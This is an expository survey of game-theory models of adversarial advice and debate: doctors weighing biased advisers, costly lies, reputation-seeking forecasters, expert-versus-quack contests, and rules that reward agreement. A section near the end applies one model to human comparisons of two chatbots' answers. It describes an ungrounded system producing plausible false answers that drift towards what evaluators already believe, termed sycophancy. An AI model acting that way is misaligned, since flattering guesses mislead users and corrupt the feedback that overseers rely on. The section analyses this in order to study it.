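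Extra evidence can even hurt the side that deserves to win. Suppose the wrong side holds rock, paper or scissors, each equally likely, and the right side holds only the one that beats it. The judge can apply the usual rules of the game and never be wrong. If the right side instead holds all three, it no longer knows what the other side holds and has to guess, and every rule the judge could choose has an error of at least one sixth.

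Designing a perfect rule is also hard in general. A computer can quickly calculate the error of any given rule, but Heckett and Conitzer prove that deciding whether a rule with no error exists is NP-complete. A fast method for answering that question in every case would also give fast methods for thousands of other hard problems, and nobody has found one. The difficulty matters less when the evidence is lopsided, because a random ranking is then almost perfect.

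All of these results assume that the politician commits to a rule, announcing it in advance and then following it. In the example with 32 and 8 cases, keeping this promise is usually easy, because a very high-ranked set is a sign that the economist had many cases to choose from. But a politician who started with a strong opinion, or found the losing examples more striking, might be tempted to ignore the ranking. Economists who expected this would submit their most striking examples instead, and their choices would no longer reveal how much evidence they had.

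Even a judge who keeps her promises can't enforce some rules. In a debate with several turns, she sees the reply a debater gave but not the one that debater would have given to another argument, so she can't reward or punish the unseen reply. Heckett and Conitzer leave open how well a judge can do under this restriction. They also leave open how to describe a rule briefly. In their example, the politician recognises 200 historical periods, so a full ranking would have to cover about 129 million entries.

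### When a bigger lie costs more

Evidence is often softer than a trial report but harder than cheap talk. In the model by Sanesi and Vaccari, for example, news sources can misreport the facts, but a bigger lie takes more work and does more damage to their reputation if it comes out. In *Competition in Signaling*, Vaccari (2021) worked out in detail how two opposed advisers behave when lying has drawbacks of this kind.

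Suppose the state *s* is how much better drug A is than drug B for the patient. The doctor wants to prescribe A when *s* is positive and B when it is negative. Each adviser cares about the patient as much as the doctor does, but also gets 1 if their own firm's drug is prescribed. Firm A's adviser therefore gains *s* + 1 if the doctor prescribes A instead of B, and firm B's adviser gains 1 − *s* if she prescribes B instead of A. Both advisers report a value for *s* at the same time, and an adviser who gives a false value loses the square of its distance from the truth.

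These costs rule out babbling. If the doctor ignored the reports, the advisers would have no reason to lie and would tell the truth, so she should listen to them.

They don't make the advisers completely honest. Suppose both always told the truth. If the doctor would prescribe A after hearing 0.01 from firm A's adviser and −0.01 from firm B's, then firm A's adviser will report 0.01 when the truth is −0.01, since the lie costs 0.0004 and gains 0.99. If she would prescribe B, firm B's adviser will report −0.01 when the truth is 0.01. So in every equilibrium, at least one adviser sometimes misreports.

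The doctor may still always choose the right drug. In one equilibrium, she prescribes A only if firm A's adviser reports at least 1. The adviser does so when A is better, but not when B is better, because the lie would then cost more than it gains. But if both advisers truthfully report a value of 0.5, the doctor must prescribe B, even though both have told her that A is better and firm B's adviser had no reason to lie in A's favour. Vaccari rejects such equilibria as implausible, and proves that no equilibrium in which the doctor is always right survives a small chance that she misreads a report.

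In the equilibria that Vaccari considers more plausible, the doctor treats the two advisers alike and follows whichever makes the more extreme claim. Both advisers tell the truth when one drug is better by more than 0.39. In closer cases they choose between true and false reports at random. If A is the better drug, Vaccari's formulas give these results:

| How much better A is | Firm A's adviser tells the truth | Firm B's adviser tells the truth | The doctor prescribes the wrong drug |
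|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4% | 49% | 29% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 80% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 51% | 96% | 4% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The adviser with the better drug misreports more often. If the truth is 0.2 and firm A's adviser reports exactly that, firm B's adviser can win with any report below −0.2. Firm A's adviser therefore usually exaggerates, claiming up to 0.69, so that firm B's adviser would need a bigger, costlier lie to win. This keeps firm B's adviser honest most of the time.

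When firm B's adviser tells the truth, both reports favour A, and the doctor can work out the exact value. She knows neither adviser ever misreports against their own firm, so the lower report must be true. When the reports favour different drugs, she learns only that the true value lies between them.

Large lies are more common than small ones if each further step away from the truth costs more than the last, as in this example, and less common if each further step costs less. This is because each adviser has to lie at rates that leave the other indifferent between reports, so the other's costs determine how often each lie occurs.

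Vaccari applies the model to courts. In 1998, Hyun Song Shin compared hearings in which two opposed parties present verifiable evidence with investigations by the judge alone, and found that the hearings always led to better decisions. Shin suspected that this depended on the evidence being verifiable. Vaccari confirms this by showing that a judge whose own investigation is reliable enough does better than one who listens to parties who sometimes lie. This doesn't show that most investigations are that reliable.

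### When a second source helps

In the example, the doctor can decide better by hearing both advisers than by hearing only one, even though each lies some of the time. Suppose she consults only firm A's adviser, and every value of *s* is equally likely. In the least informative equilibrium that Sanesi and Vaccari consider, the adviser reports 0.39 whenever the truth is between −0.39 and 0.39. The doctor can't do better than to prescribe A after this report, so she is wrong in half of these close cases. With both advisers she is wrong in about 18% of them, and her average loss from wrong decisions falls by about four fifths.

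But the doctor could also be more sceptical of a single adviser, and refuse to prescribe A unless the adviser reports at least 1. As before, the adviser gains from making this claim only when A is better, so the doctor always makes the right choice and doesn't need a second adviser. Sanesi and Vaccari show that standard tests of off-path beliefs don't exclude this equilibrium.

They therefore propose their own test for comparing one adviser with two. It requires the doctor to be cautious about any exact report that an adviser uses in many different states. It selects the least informative equilibrium when there is one adviser and the equilibrium in the table when there are two. Under this test, adding a second adviser with the opposite bias always helps if the two advisers' positions are symmetrical, and also helps in asymmetrical cases if lying is costly enough for the second adviser. The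 second adviser then rarely misleads the doctor but still stops the first from getting away with large exaggerations.

Sanesi and Vaccari acknowledge that the caution is an assumption and does not follow from Bayes' rule. Their result is a good reason to add an opposed source who has a lot to lose by lying, but a weaker reason to add one who has little to lose.

They also find that better decisions by the judge don't necessarily raise total welfare, because one adviser may gain more from a wrong decision than the judge loses. This matters for policy on news markets, but not for a judge who only wants the right answer.

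### Adding evidence or discrediting it

An adviser who can't lie may still be able to weaken the other side's evidence. Firm B's adviser could respond to a good trial of drug A with another trial, or could attack the researchers until the doctor no longer knows how to interpret their results. *Constructive versus toxic argumentation in debates* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2024) compares these two responses. An accuser first decides how much to reveal to an audience. The respondent can only add information in a constructive debate, and can only blur what the accuser has revealed in a toxic one.

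Constructive and toxic debates differ most when one debater's gain is the other's loss. In a constructive debate, either debater can reveal everything. If one debater gained from the audience learning less, the other would lose and could reveal the rest, so full disclosure is an equilibrium. In a toxic debate, either debater can make sure that the audience learns nothing, the accuser by revealing nothing and the respondent by blurring everything. By the same reasoning, it is an equilibrium for the audience to learn nothing. Under common assumptions about the audience and the debaters' attitudes to risk, neither kind of debate has any other equilibrium outcome. These outcomes don't depend on which side the audience favoured at the start.

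When the debaters' interests are only partly opposed, both may prefer a debate that leaves the audience partly uninformed. In one of Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk's examples, the state is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Half of the audience supports the accuser if its estimate of the state is above 1/3, and the other half if its estimate is above 2/3. Each debater's payoff is the square of their share of the audience, so both prefer an even chance of winning everyone to a certain half. If the audience learns the exact state, it splits evenly a third of the time, and each debater gets 5/12 on average. If it learns only whether the state is above or below 1/2, one side always wins everyone, and each debater gets 1/2 on average.

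Still, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk prove that a toxic debate can't leave the audience better informed than a constructive one, unless both debaters get exactly the same payoffs from the two kinds of debate. When both debaters dislike risk, a toxic debate again has an equilibrium that reveals nothing, while a constructive one usually reveals something.

They assume that the debaters choose their strategies before learning the facts and can't change them afterwards. But the advisers in the doctor's case already know the data when they decide what to say. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk conjecture that the extreme results also hold for such advisers.

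The respondent's power in a toxic debate is also unlimited, because the audience receives the accuser's message only after the respondent has blurred it. The result is therefore more relevant to a doctor who only hears the advisers argue about a trial than to one who can also read the report.

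## What if debaters mainly want to be the one believed?

Most of the advisers so far have wanted to influence which drug or dose the doctor prescribes, but an adviser might care only about whether the doctor trusts them. This motive led advisers who spoke in turn to repeat what earlier speakers had said. It also distorts the advice of someone who speaks alone, as Ottaviani and Sørensen showed in *Reputational cheap talk* (2006).

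### Why advisers play safe

Suppose the right dose of a drug varies between patients, following a bell curve with a mean of 50 milligrams and a standard deviation of 10. An adviser examines one patient and gets a reading of 70 for the right dose. Such readings also have a typical error of 10, so the reading and the mean dose are equally good guides, and the adviser's best estimate is 60, halfway between them. The doctor will later find out the right dose, and the closer the adviser's reading was to it, the more able she will think the adviser is.

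If the doctor expects an honest estimate, she will infer from "60" that the adviser's reading was 70. But the adviser thinks the right dose is probably around 60, so a reading of 70 is likely to look about 10 milligrams off. The adviser is likely to look more accurate by saying "55", which is what an honest adviser with a reading of 60 would say. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows that the best lie in general is to pretend that the reading was equal to the adviser's best estimate.

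A doctor who knows this trick could take "55" to mean a reading of 70, but then the adviser would say "52.5". Whenever she can work out the exact reading from the report, the adviser has a reason to fake a different one. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that when evidence varies continuously, full honesty fails for almost every combination of prior opinion and payoffs. One exception is a doctor who starts with no opinion about the dose, so that no answer is safer than any other. Another is an adviser whose reading is either exactly right or worthless, because any answer other than the reading is practically certain to be wrong.

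The adviser in the example can still say whether the reading was above or below 50, and doing so is always an equilibrium in this bell-curve model. The doctor then prescribes 55.6 after "above" and 44.4 after "below". Her average squared error is 68, compared with 100 without advice and 50 with honest reports. This is partial pooling, as with Crawford and Sobel's biased adviser, even though this adviser doesn't care what the doctor prescribes. In a related model, *Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 1999) finds that an adviser can use at most two claims, which convey the direction of the evidence but not its strength.

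### A prize for the best forecast

Competition can instead push advisers toward bold forecasts. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2013) points out that the most accurate forecaster gets far more attention than the second best, and that a sole winner gets more glory than one who shares the prize. A bold forecast is less likely to win, but a forecaster who wins with one stands out more.

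Ottaviani and Sørensen work this out for a contest with a very large number of forecasters, in which only the most accurate win. If the right dose is unusual, few rivals will have named it, so each forecaster moves their forecast away from 50. In the example, the weight forecasters give their own reading rises from 50% to about 62%, and a reading of 70 produces a forecast of 62.4. A doctor who understands the contest can still calculate the reading from the forecast, so she loses no information. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite studies of professional forecasters that fit this pattern, in which high forecasts tended to be too high.

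Wanting a better reputation than one's rivals doesn't necessarily have this effect. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that if advisers have independent evidence and their payoffs depend on how able each of them really is, each behaves as they would if advising alone. This is because nothing one adviser says changes how the doctor will rate the others on average. But the result doesn't cover a doctor who gives the whole reward to whichever adviser she thinks is more likely to be the able one.

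### An expert and a quack

*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) analyses a judge of this kind. In terms of the doctor's problem, the right dose is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 milligrams. One adviser, the expert, knows it exactly, and the other, the quack, knows nothing about it. The advisers know which of them is the expert, but the doctor thinks it is equally likely to be either. Both advisers name a dose at the same time.

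The doctor also has a rough reading of her own, which the advisers can't see. It may be up to 25 milligrams too high or too low, with every error in that range equally likely. After hearing both answers, she must pick one adviser. She wants to pick the expert, and each adviser only wants to be picked.

In the equilibrium that is best for the doctor, the expert names the right dose and the quack names one at random, with every dose equally likely. The quack's answers then have the same overall distribution as the right doses, so the doctor can't recognise a quack from the answer alone.

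She can, however, compare both answers with her reading. The expert's answer is always plausible, meaning within 25 milligrams of the reading. If the quack's answer isn't, she knows who the expert is and therefore the right dose. If both are plausible, she learns nothing about who is who. Suppose her reading is 70 and the advisers say 55 and 90. Either 55 is right and her reading is 15 too high, or 90 is right and her reading is 20 too low. The two errors are equally likely, and the quack was as likely to say 90 in the first case as 55 in the second, so the odds are even.

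### Why the doctor should favour the more extreme answer

Tossing a coin to break such a tie would give the quack a reason to name a dose in the middle of the scale, because the doctor's reading is more likely to be within 25 milligrams of a middle dose than of one at the end.

| Dose the quack names | Chance that it is plausible | Quack's chance of winning if the doctor tosses a coin | Share of ties the quack must win for a 20.8% chance overall |
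|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 25% | 42% |
| 25 or 75 | 44% | 22% | 48% |
| 10 or 90 | 34% | 17% | 61% |
| 0 or 100 | 25% | 12.5% | 83% |

If the doctor settled ties by tossing a coin, the quack would always say 50. She would then know that anyone who said 50 was almost certainly the quack, so he would want to say something else. He is willing to name doses at random from the whole scale only if they all give him the same chance of winning. To make the chances equal, the doctor has to let extreme answers win more of the ties, as the last column shows.

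Hörner and Onuchic construct a rule that does this. When both answers are plausible, the doctor picks the one further from the middle of the scale with a probability that rises with its distance, from one half near the middle to 63% for an answer of 75, 76% for 90 and 83% at the end. With answers of 55 and 90, she therefore picks the adviser who said 90 about three times in four. This doesn't reduce her chance of being right, because both answers are equally likely to be correct.

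Exaggerating can lower the expert's chance of winning, even though the rule favours extreme answers. Suppose the right dose is 50. If the expert says 50, the answer is certain to be plausible, and the expert wins 71% of the time. If the expert says 75, the answer wins 54% of the ties instead of 42%, but it is implausible whenever the doctor's reading is below 50, which is half the time. The expert would then win at most 64% of the time, even if the doctor picked the expert whenever neither answer was plausible.

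The same reasoning applies whatever the right dose is. The rule makes all answers equally good for someone who knows nothing about the dose. The expert's only advantage is knowing which answer is sure to be plausible, and an expert who lies loses that advantage.

### How much the doctor learns

The doctor's reading is between 25 and 75 half the time, and the quack's random answer then has an even chance of being plausible. When her reading is outside that range, his answer is plausible a third of the time on average. Overall, both answers are plausible with probability

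½ × ½ + ½ × ⅓ = 5/12

She picks the wrong adviser in half of these cases, or 20.8% of all cases. In the other 7/12 (58.3%), she learns the right dose for certain.

Hörner and Onuchic define ε as the doctor's largest error divided by half the scale, so ε = 25/50 = 0.5 here. The doctor picks the wrong adviser with probability ε/2 − ε²/6 and learns the exact dose with probability 1 − ε + ε²/3.

| Largest error in the doctor's reading | Picks the wrong adviser | Learns the exact dose | Average squared error without advice | Average squared error with advice |
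|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mg (ε = 0.2) | 9% | 81% | 30 | 3 |
| 25 mg (ε = 0.5) | 21% | 58% | 156 | 36 |
| 50 mg (ε = 1) | 33% | 33% | 417 | 167 |

A doctor who already knows more is more likely to learn the exact dose, but one who knows less reduces her average error by more. Hörner and Onuchic apply this to news audiences, where the same mix of reliable and unreliable sources can widen the gap between better-informed and less-informed people in their chance of knowing the exact truth, while narrowing the gap in their average error.

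### Why promises and longer debates don't help

The doctor can't do better by committing to a different rule in advance. Whatever rule she announces, the quack can claim to be the expert and name a random dose. Her reading then fits both answers equally well in 5 cases out of 12, and she can't be right in more than half of those. Hörner and Onuchic prove that commitment doesn't help by noting that once the expert is honest, the doctor wins exactly when the quack loses. When two players' interests are completely opposed, neither gains by committing to a strategy first.

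A longer debate doesn't help either, because the quack can choose a random dose and then argue throughout as the expert would if that dose were right. Letting the advisers speak in turn can make things worse, because a quack who speaks second can name a dose so close to the expert's that the doctor's reading is unlikely to show which dose is right. If her reading is always off by less than 12.5 milligrams, every equilibrium with an honest expert is worse for her when the second adviser hears the first.

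This is weaker evidence against real debates than it may seem. An expert in the model knows only a single number, which a quack can easily make up. Faking knowledge of a whole subject under questioning is harder. Hörner and Onuchic leave open whether splitting a debate into several topics or letting the speakers question each other would help, since an expert may know what the other speaker doesn't know.

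The doctor also has to pick one of the advisers. If she could commit to picking neither, she could always identify the expert, because both advisers know who it is. For example, she could announce that she will pick an adviser only if the other admits to being the quack. The quack then can't win whatever he says, so he has no reason to lie.

### Other equilibria and other motives

Even without such a promise, the best equilibrium is only one of many. In a babbling equilibrium, the doctor picks the wrong adviser half the time. In another, the expert says only whether the dose is above or below 50, and the quack guesses. If they disagree, the doctor picks the one whose answer fits her reading, and if they agree, she picks at random. With readings that are off by up to 25 milligrams, she picks the wrong adviser 31% of the time. The model doesn't guarantee that the players will settle on the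 equilibrium with a 21% error.

The result also depends on why Hörner and Onuchic's advisers want to look well informed. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, advisers value reputation for its own sake, so two equally credible advisers must get the same reward. This has the same effect as choosing between them by coin toss, and it encourages safe answers. Hörner and Onuchic's doctor can favour one of two equally credible advisers because she is choosing whom to rely on. Their model therefore suits people competing for a job or an audience better than people who value esteem for its own sake.

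Neither adviser cares which dose the doctor prescribes. If the expert worked for the drug's maker and the doctor followed whichever adviser she picked, the expert might accept a lower chance of winning to get a higher dose prescribed. The model doesn't cover debaters who want to influence the decision as well as win.

### When the quack plays safe

The quack in the main model doesn't lean towards safe answers, but this depends on the model's even distributions. Suppose instead that the right dose is most likely to be close to 50, with the likelihood falling steadily to zero at 0 and 100. With the same error of up to 25 milligrams in the doctor's reading, Hörner and Onuchic's formula implies that the quack will never name a dose below about 11 or above about 89. Within that range, he still copies the distribution of true answers. More extreme doses are so rarely plausible that he would lose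 by naming them even if the doctor picked him every time they were plausible. About 5% of the right doses are outside the range, and the expert still reports them honestly, so the doctor can be sure that anyone who names such a dose is the expert.

A good reputation has a similar effect. Suppose all doses are again equally likely, but the doctor thinks the first adviser is twice as likely as the second to be the expert. If the first adviser is the quack, he names only doses between 25 and 75, because the doctor already leans towards him and he doesn't need to take risks. If the second adviser is the quack, he still uses the whole scale. The expert is honest in both cases, and the doctor picks the wrong adviser 16% of the time instead of 21%.

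In the main model and these variations, the doctor has to break some ties in exactly the right proportions, although she doesn't care how she breaks them. A further version of the model makes this fragile-looking requirement more believable. If the errors in the doctor's reading follow a smooth curve, with large errors rarer than small ones, her reading usually favours one answer at least slightly. The quack still uses the whole scale but names doses near the middle more often than those doses are correct. An answer near the middle is then a little suspicious in itself, so the doctor has a reason of her own to lean towards the more extreme answer. She still picks the more moderate answer when her reading is near the middle.

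Honesty also survives when the expert's knowledge is imperfect and the quack knows something, as long as the quack knows only a noisier version of what the expert knows. If each has separate noisy evidence, as many real experts who disagree do, the quack's evidence can help predict the doctor's reading in ways the expert's doesn't, and Hörner and Onuchic's proof no longer works.

### Choosing between two chatbots' answers

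Hörner and Onuchic's main application is to AI chatbots, which developers train partly by showing people two answers to the same question and rewarding the kind they prefer. In the application, one system is grounded, meaning it has the document, data or tool needed to answer the question. The other lacks this but can still produce a plausible answer. The human evaluator has some background knowledge and wants to reward the grounded system.

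In the model, these comparisons can be enough to make the grounded system answer truthfully. All hallucinations (false answers presented as fact) then come from the ungrounded system. If true answers are evenly spread, the false ones are just as varied. The false answers move towards what the evaluator already expects if the true answers cluster there, or if the ungrounded system has the better reputation. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. Hörner and Onuchic suggest testing these predictions by changing the subject of the questions or what evaluators know about each system's identity and reputation.

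The application assumes that exactly one of the two systems has the information and that both "know" which one it is. It fits best when the systems rely on different data or tools. The application also needs evaluators who favour the less expected of two equally plausible answers. Hörner and Onuchic cite a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, which found that human preference data reward answers that match users' beliefs. If evaluators break ties in favour of what they already believe, the ungrounded system does best by guessing those beliefs, and the model no longer guarantees that the grounded system will be honest.

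## Can the judge do better by fixing rules or rewards in advance?

The doctor choosing between two drugs had to treat her patient, so when her advisers disagreed she ran a test and followed the result. Suppose instead that she doesn't have to prescribe either drug and can commit to a rule in advance. A simple rule is to prescribe nothing if the advisers disagree.

### No decision without agreement

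As before, both advisers know which drug is right, and each gets *w* for a correct decision and *g* for a sale. If the doctor prescribes nothing, both get nothing.

Suppose B is the right drug and firm B's adviser says so. Under the new rule, firm A's adviser gets *w* for agreeing and nothing for saying "A", so that adviser does better by telling the truth whenever *w* is above zero, however large *g* is. When the doctor settled disagreements with her test, *w* had to be at least as large as *g* because a liar had a chance of winning.

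The rule works only if "no decision" is bad for both advisers. If the patient is already taking drug A, prescribing nothing new leaves the patient on A. Firm A's adviser can then get *g* by disagreeing, so *w* again has to be at least as large as *g*.

It also depends on the advisers knowing the state for certain. If each misreads the data 5% of the time, independently of the other, an adviser who falsely recommends their own drug may still succeed, because the other may have misread the data in that drug's favour. The advisers will then be honest only if *w* is at least a ninth of *g*, or a quarter of *g* if they misread the data 10% of the time. With 5% errors, honest advisers also disagree in about 10% of cases, and those patients get no drug.

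### Why the promise is hard to keep

After a disagreement, the doctor still has her test, which is right 80% of the time. If the wrong drug is no worse for the patient than no drug, she would rather follow the test than do nothing. Advisers who expect her to follow the test will behave as if she had never announced the rule.

The judge would want to keep her promise only if the wrong drug did more than four times as much harm as the right drug did good. If her test were right 90% of the time, the harm would have to be more than nine times as great. So a judge with better information of her own finds the promise harder to keep.

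The advisers don't need to be sure that the doctor will keep her promise. With *w* = 1 and *g* = 3, a liar expects 1.4 if she uses the test and nothing if she refuses to decide, while an honest adviser gets 1. Honesty is better if there is at least a 29% chance that she will keep her promise. If *w* is only 0.1, the chance has to be at least 85%.

### Other equilibria under the same rule

The rule eliminates the pooling equilibrium in which each adviser argues for their own drug, since the adviser whose drug is wrong would do better by conceding. But it allows other pooling equilibria, such as one in which both advisers say "A" whatever the data show. When B is right, firm B's adviser gets nothing, and would still get nothing by objecting. Neither adviser gains by changing their answer, and the doctor is right only half the time.

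This equilibrium is fragile. Firm B's adviser loses nothing by saying "B" and gains if firm A's adviser also says "B". If the wrong drug is worse for the patient than no drug, an adviser with any concern for the patient will object, so honesty is the only equilibrium.

Economists use the term "implementation" for designing rules under which every equilibrium leads to the desired decision. Moore and Repullo, in *Nash Implementation*, worked out exactly when such rules exist, for two participants and for three or more. The problem is harder when the participants have separate and imperfect evidence.

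### Experts who care only about the right decision

Glazer and Rubinstein (1998), in *Motives and Implementation*, studied this problem with an odd number of experts, at least three. Drugs A and B are equally likely to be right. Each expert has separate evidence, and the probability that it points to the right drug is the same for every expert. The experts don't favour either drug.

Suppose three experts each have evidence that is right 70% of the time. If all three are honest, a decision based on the majority is right 78.4% of the time, compared with 70% for a decision based on one expert. Two experts are no better than one, because conflicting evidence cancels out.

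Glazer and Rubinstein compare two "cultures", or sets of motives. In one, the experts want only the right decision. In the other, each expert also wants the decision to match their own recommendation. Nobody ever finds out which drug was right, so the experts can't hope to be proved right later.

The first culture seems ideal, and all the usual procedures do have an equilibrium that makes full use of the evidence. But they also have bad ones:

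| Procedure | A bad equilibrium | Chance of the right drug |
|---|---|---|
| All three vote at once | Everyone says "A" whatever their evidence | 50% |
| They vote in turn | The first is honest and the others repeat the first vote | 70% |
| Two advise the third, who decides | The two always say "A", so the third ignores them | 70% |

No single expert can improve the decision in any of these cases by acting differently. For example, if the other two always vote for A, an honest vote from the third doesn't change the decision.

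Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no procedure avoids this problem if the experts care only about the right decision. Every procedure then has an equilibrium that does no better than a single expert. In a single round of reports, unless the decision is always the same, some combination of reports lets one expert's report decide the outcome. If the other experts make their reports in that combination whatever their evidence, and the decisive expert follows their own evidence, the decision is right 70% of the time. If another expert also used their evidence, the decision would depend on two experts' evidence, which is no better than one's, so nobody has a reason to change. In longer procedures, the experts can make fixed reports until the final step and ignore anyone who departs from them.

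Even well-meaning experts may not settle on the good equilibrium. Glazer and Rubinstein argue that groups of experts often get stuck in bad ones. Forming an honest opinion also takes work, so a referee who expects everyone else to accept a paper has little reason to read it.

The proof relies on two experts being no better than one, which is true because the example is symmetrical. If one drug is slightly more likely to be right at the start, a second expert helps, and Glazer and Rubinstein give a procedure for two experts that has only good equilibria. But other departures from symmetry don't solve the problem. Suppose one expert is right 75% of the time and the other two 70%. Only the two weaker experts together can outweigh the strongest, so adding one of them doesn't help. Every procedure then has an equilibrium in which the judge is right 75% of the time, although the judge would be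 right 80.5% of the time using all three experts' evidence.

### How wanting to be followed can help

If each expert also wants the decision to match their own recommendation, Glazer and Rubinstein's solution is to make one expert the "controller". The other experts secretly recommend drug A or drug B. At the same time, the controller chooses an even number of them, possibly zero, whose votes will count. The controller then learns how many of the counted votes went to each drug, but not who voted for which, and adds one more vote, after which the majority decides.

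In the good equilibrium with three experts, the other two vote honestly and the controller counts both votes. The controller joins them if they agree and otherwise follows his or her own evidence. This gives the doctor the full 78.4%.

The controller's two motives never conflict. If the counted votes are tied, the controller's recommendation becomes the decision. Otherwise, the controller can join the majority without reducing accuracy. The controller can therefore choose whichever group of voters leads to the best decision.

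Now suppose the other two experts always say "A". The controller does better by counting neither vote and deciding alone, which makes the decision right 70% of the time instead of 50%. The two uncounted experts can't affect the decision, so they can only hope it matches their recommendations. An expert who always says "A" matches the controller's decision half the time. An expert who votes honestly matches it 58% of the time, because that expert and the controller are both following evidence about the same fact. The two experts therefore start voting honestly, and the controller then wants to count their votes.

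Suppose instead that one expert always says "A" and the other always says "B". Their votes cancel out, so the controller loses nothing by counting both. The doctor follows the first expert's recommendation half the time. If that expert voted honestly, the doctor would follow their recommendation 79% of the time, and the decision would be no less accurate. So this isn't an equilibrium either. Glazer and Rubinstein rule out all the other possibilities in a similar way, though they consider only equilibria in which experts don't randomise.

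The controller must see only the vote totals, not who cast which vote. Otherwise, one expert might always say "A", even with evidence for B, because the controller would treat a "B" from that expert as evidence for A.

The experts can put any positive weight on each motive, but they must have both. If they cared only about the right decision, an uncounted expert would have no reason to vote honestly. If they cared only about being followed, any equilibrium would have a mirror image in which everyone acted as if their evidence pointed the other way. Experts would be just as likely to be followed in the mirror image, but it would lead to the wrong decision whenever the first equilibrium led to the right one.

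Unlike the no-decision rule, this procedure doesn't require the doctor to do something she will regret, because in equilibrium the majority's choice is the best one given all the evidence. But it doesn't solve her original problem, because Glazer and Rubinstein's experts have no favourite, while an adviser who works for firm A wants her to prescribe A whether or not the adviser recommended it.

### Small rewards for agreeing with the majority

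*Aggregation of Expert Opinions* (Gerardi, McLean and Postlewaite, 2008) allows experts to favour particular decisions. Its example is an army commander who wants to attack if the enemy is weak. The field officers know more about the enemy but may want to avoid a battle whether or not the enemy is weak.

The commander asks each officer whether the enemy is weak or strong, and whether the officer wants to attack. The commander almost always follows the majority's view of the enemy. Occasionally, the commander instead picks one officer at random for "scrutiny". If that officer's report about the enemy agrees with the majority, the commander does what that officer wanted. If it doesn't, the commander chooses at random whether to attack.

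If the other officers are honest and usually right, an honest officer will probably agree with the majority. Lying reduces the officer's chance of passing scrutiny and rarely changes the majority's view. Even a small chance of scrutiny can therefore keep officers honest.

The smallest chance of scrutiny that makes honesty worthwhile depends on how many officers there are and how accurate they are. This table gives that chance when the enemy is equally likely to be weak or strong and every officer wants to avoid an attack in either case.

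| Accuracy of each officer | Three officers | Five officers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 39% |
| 99% | 11% | 0.6% |
| 99.9% | 1.2% | 0.006% |

With three officers who are right 90% of the time, the commander would have to give up control in most cases. With five who are right 99% of the time, the commander follows the majority 99.4% of the time. The result improves because one vote rarely matters. A lie by one of the five changes the majority only if the other four split evenly, which happens about once in 1,700 cases.

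Gerardi and colleagues prove that a more complicated version also works with many less accurate experts. As the number of experts grows, each is less likely to face scrutiny, which weakens the reward for honesty. But the chance that one report changes the decision, and so the incentive to lie, falls even faster.

The commander doesn't need to know what any officer wants, since the officers have good reason to say so themselves. Battaglini's method of asking each adviser about the other's interest, by contrast, required the doctor to know the direction of each adviser's bias. The commander does need to know roughly how accurate the least accurate officer is, to set the chance of scrutiny. A commander who is unsure can scrutinise officers more often than necessary, but will then make more bad decisions.

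Commitment is essential here too, because when the majority says the enemy is weak and the chosen officer wants to avoid battle, the commander has to call off an attack that looks like a good idea. Unlike the threat to make no decision, this promise hurts the commander even when everyone is honest. Gerardi and colleagues suggest that the promise is easier to keep if an institution fixes the rule before the experts learn anything, as with juries, or if the same decision maker faces new groups of experts repeatedly and has a reputation to protect.

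The scheme has other equilibria. If every officer always says that the enemy is strong, each agrees with the majority and the commander never attacks. Officers who want to avoid battle would prefer this to honesty. The whole group can gain by agreeing to report this way, but groups smaller than a majority have little to gain when the officers are very accurate.

Another weakness is that the officers must already have their information. No single report matters much, which makes the scheme cheap but also gives each officer little incentive to go out and look for the enemy.

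### Paying two advocates to look for evidence

A judge can pay people to search for evidence, but she may not be able to write a contract that says how good the evidence must be. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argue in *Advocates* that it can then be cheaper to hire two people to argue for opposite sides than to hire one neutral investigator. This could help explain why courts rely on a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, neither of whom has the task of finding the truth.

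*Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) gives a simple account of the model. A decision maker can choose A, B or the status quo. There may be evidence for A, for B, for both or for neither. If a search finds evidence for only one option, she chooses that option. If it finds evidence for both or for neither, she keeps the status quo. She can see the evidence, but the contract can tie pay only to her decision, and pay can't be negative.

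Suppose each search costs the investigator 1,000 and finds evidence 40% of the time. A single investigator who has searched for evidence for A has little reason to search for evidence for B as well, because if the first search succeeded, a second success would cancel it out and return the decision to the status quo. The decision maker can't fix this by paying the investigator when the status quo is kept, because the investigator could earn that money without searching.

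The decision maker therefore has to offer a large payment for a decision in either direction. A second search costs 1,000 and raises the chance of such a decision from 40% to 48%, so it is worth doing only if the payment is at least 1,000/0.08, or 12,500. At that payment, she pays an average of 0.48 × 12,500, or 6,000, for work that costs 2,000.

Two advocates don't have this conflict. Each searches for evidence for one side and gets paid only if that side wins. An advocate who searches wins 24% of the time, because the search must succeed and the rival's must fail. A payment of about 4,167 for winning is enough to make searching worthwhile, and the decision maker pays each advocate 1,000 on average.

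| Chance that a search succeeds | Average pay for one investigator | Average pay for two advocates |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,250 | 2,000 |
| 25% | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| 40% | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| 50% or more | No payment is enough | 2,000 |

When searches succeed at least half the time, a second search no longer makes a decision for A or B more likely, so the investigator never does both searches.

Advocates can cost more than this when the search has two periods, as it does in the model by Beniers and colleagues. If A's advocate finds evidence in the first period, B's advocate can at best bring the decision back to the status quo. To keep B's advocate searching, the decision maker also has to pay for a decision to keep the status quo, and the advocates can then sometimes earn money without finding anything. Evidence also becomes harder to find after a failed search, so pay that is high enough for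 the second period is too generous for the first.

The decision maker can reduce these extra payments by having the advocates search one after the other. She can then base the second advocate's payment on what the first one found. In the example, the second advocate gets 2,500 for restoring the status quo if the first found evidence, or for winning if the first found none. Beniers and colleagues compare this with government budgets, where spending ministries make their case before the finance ministry looks for cuts. However, searching in sequence means that decisions take longer or rest on less evidence.

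A later extension, *Partisan Advocates*, finds that people who already favour a side cost less to hire than impartial ones, especially when they act as advocates. The bias that makes the doctor's advisers unreliable can therefore help when the main problem is getting people to put in effort.

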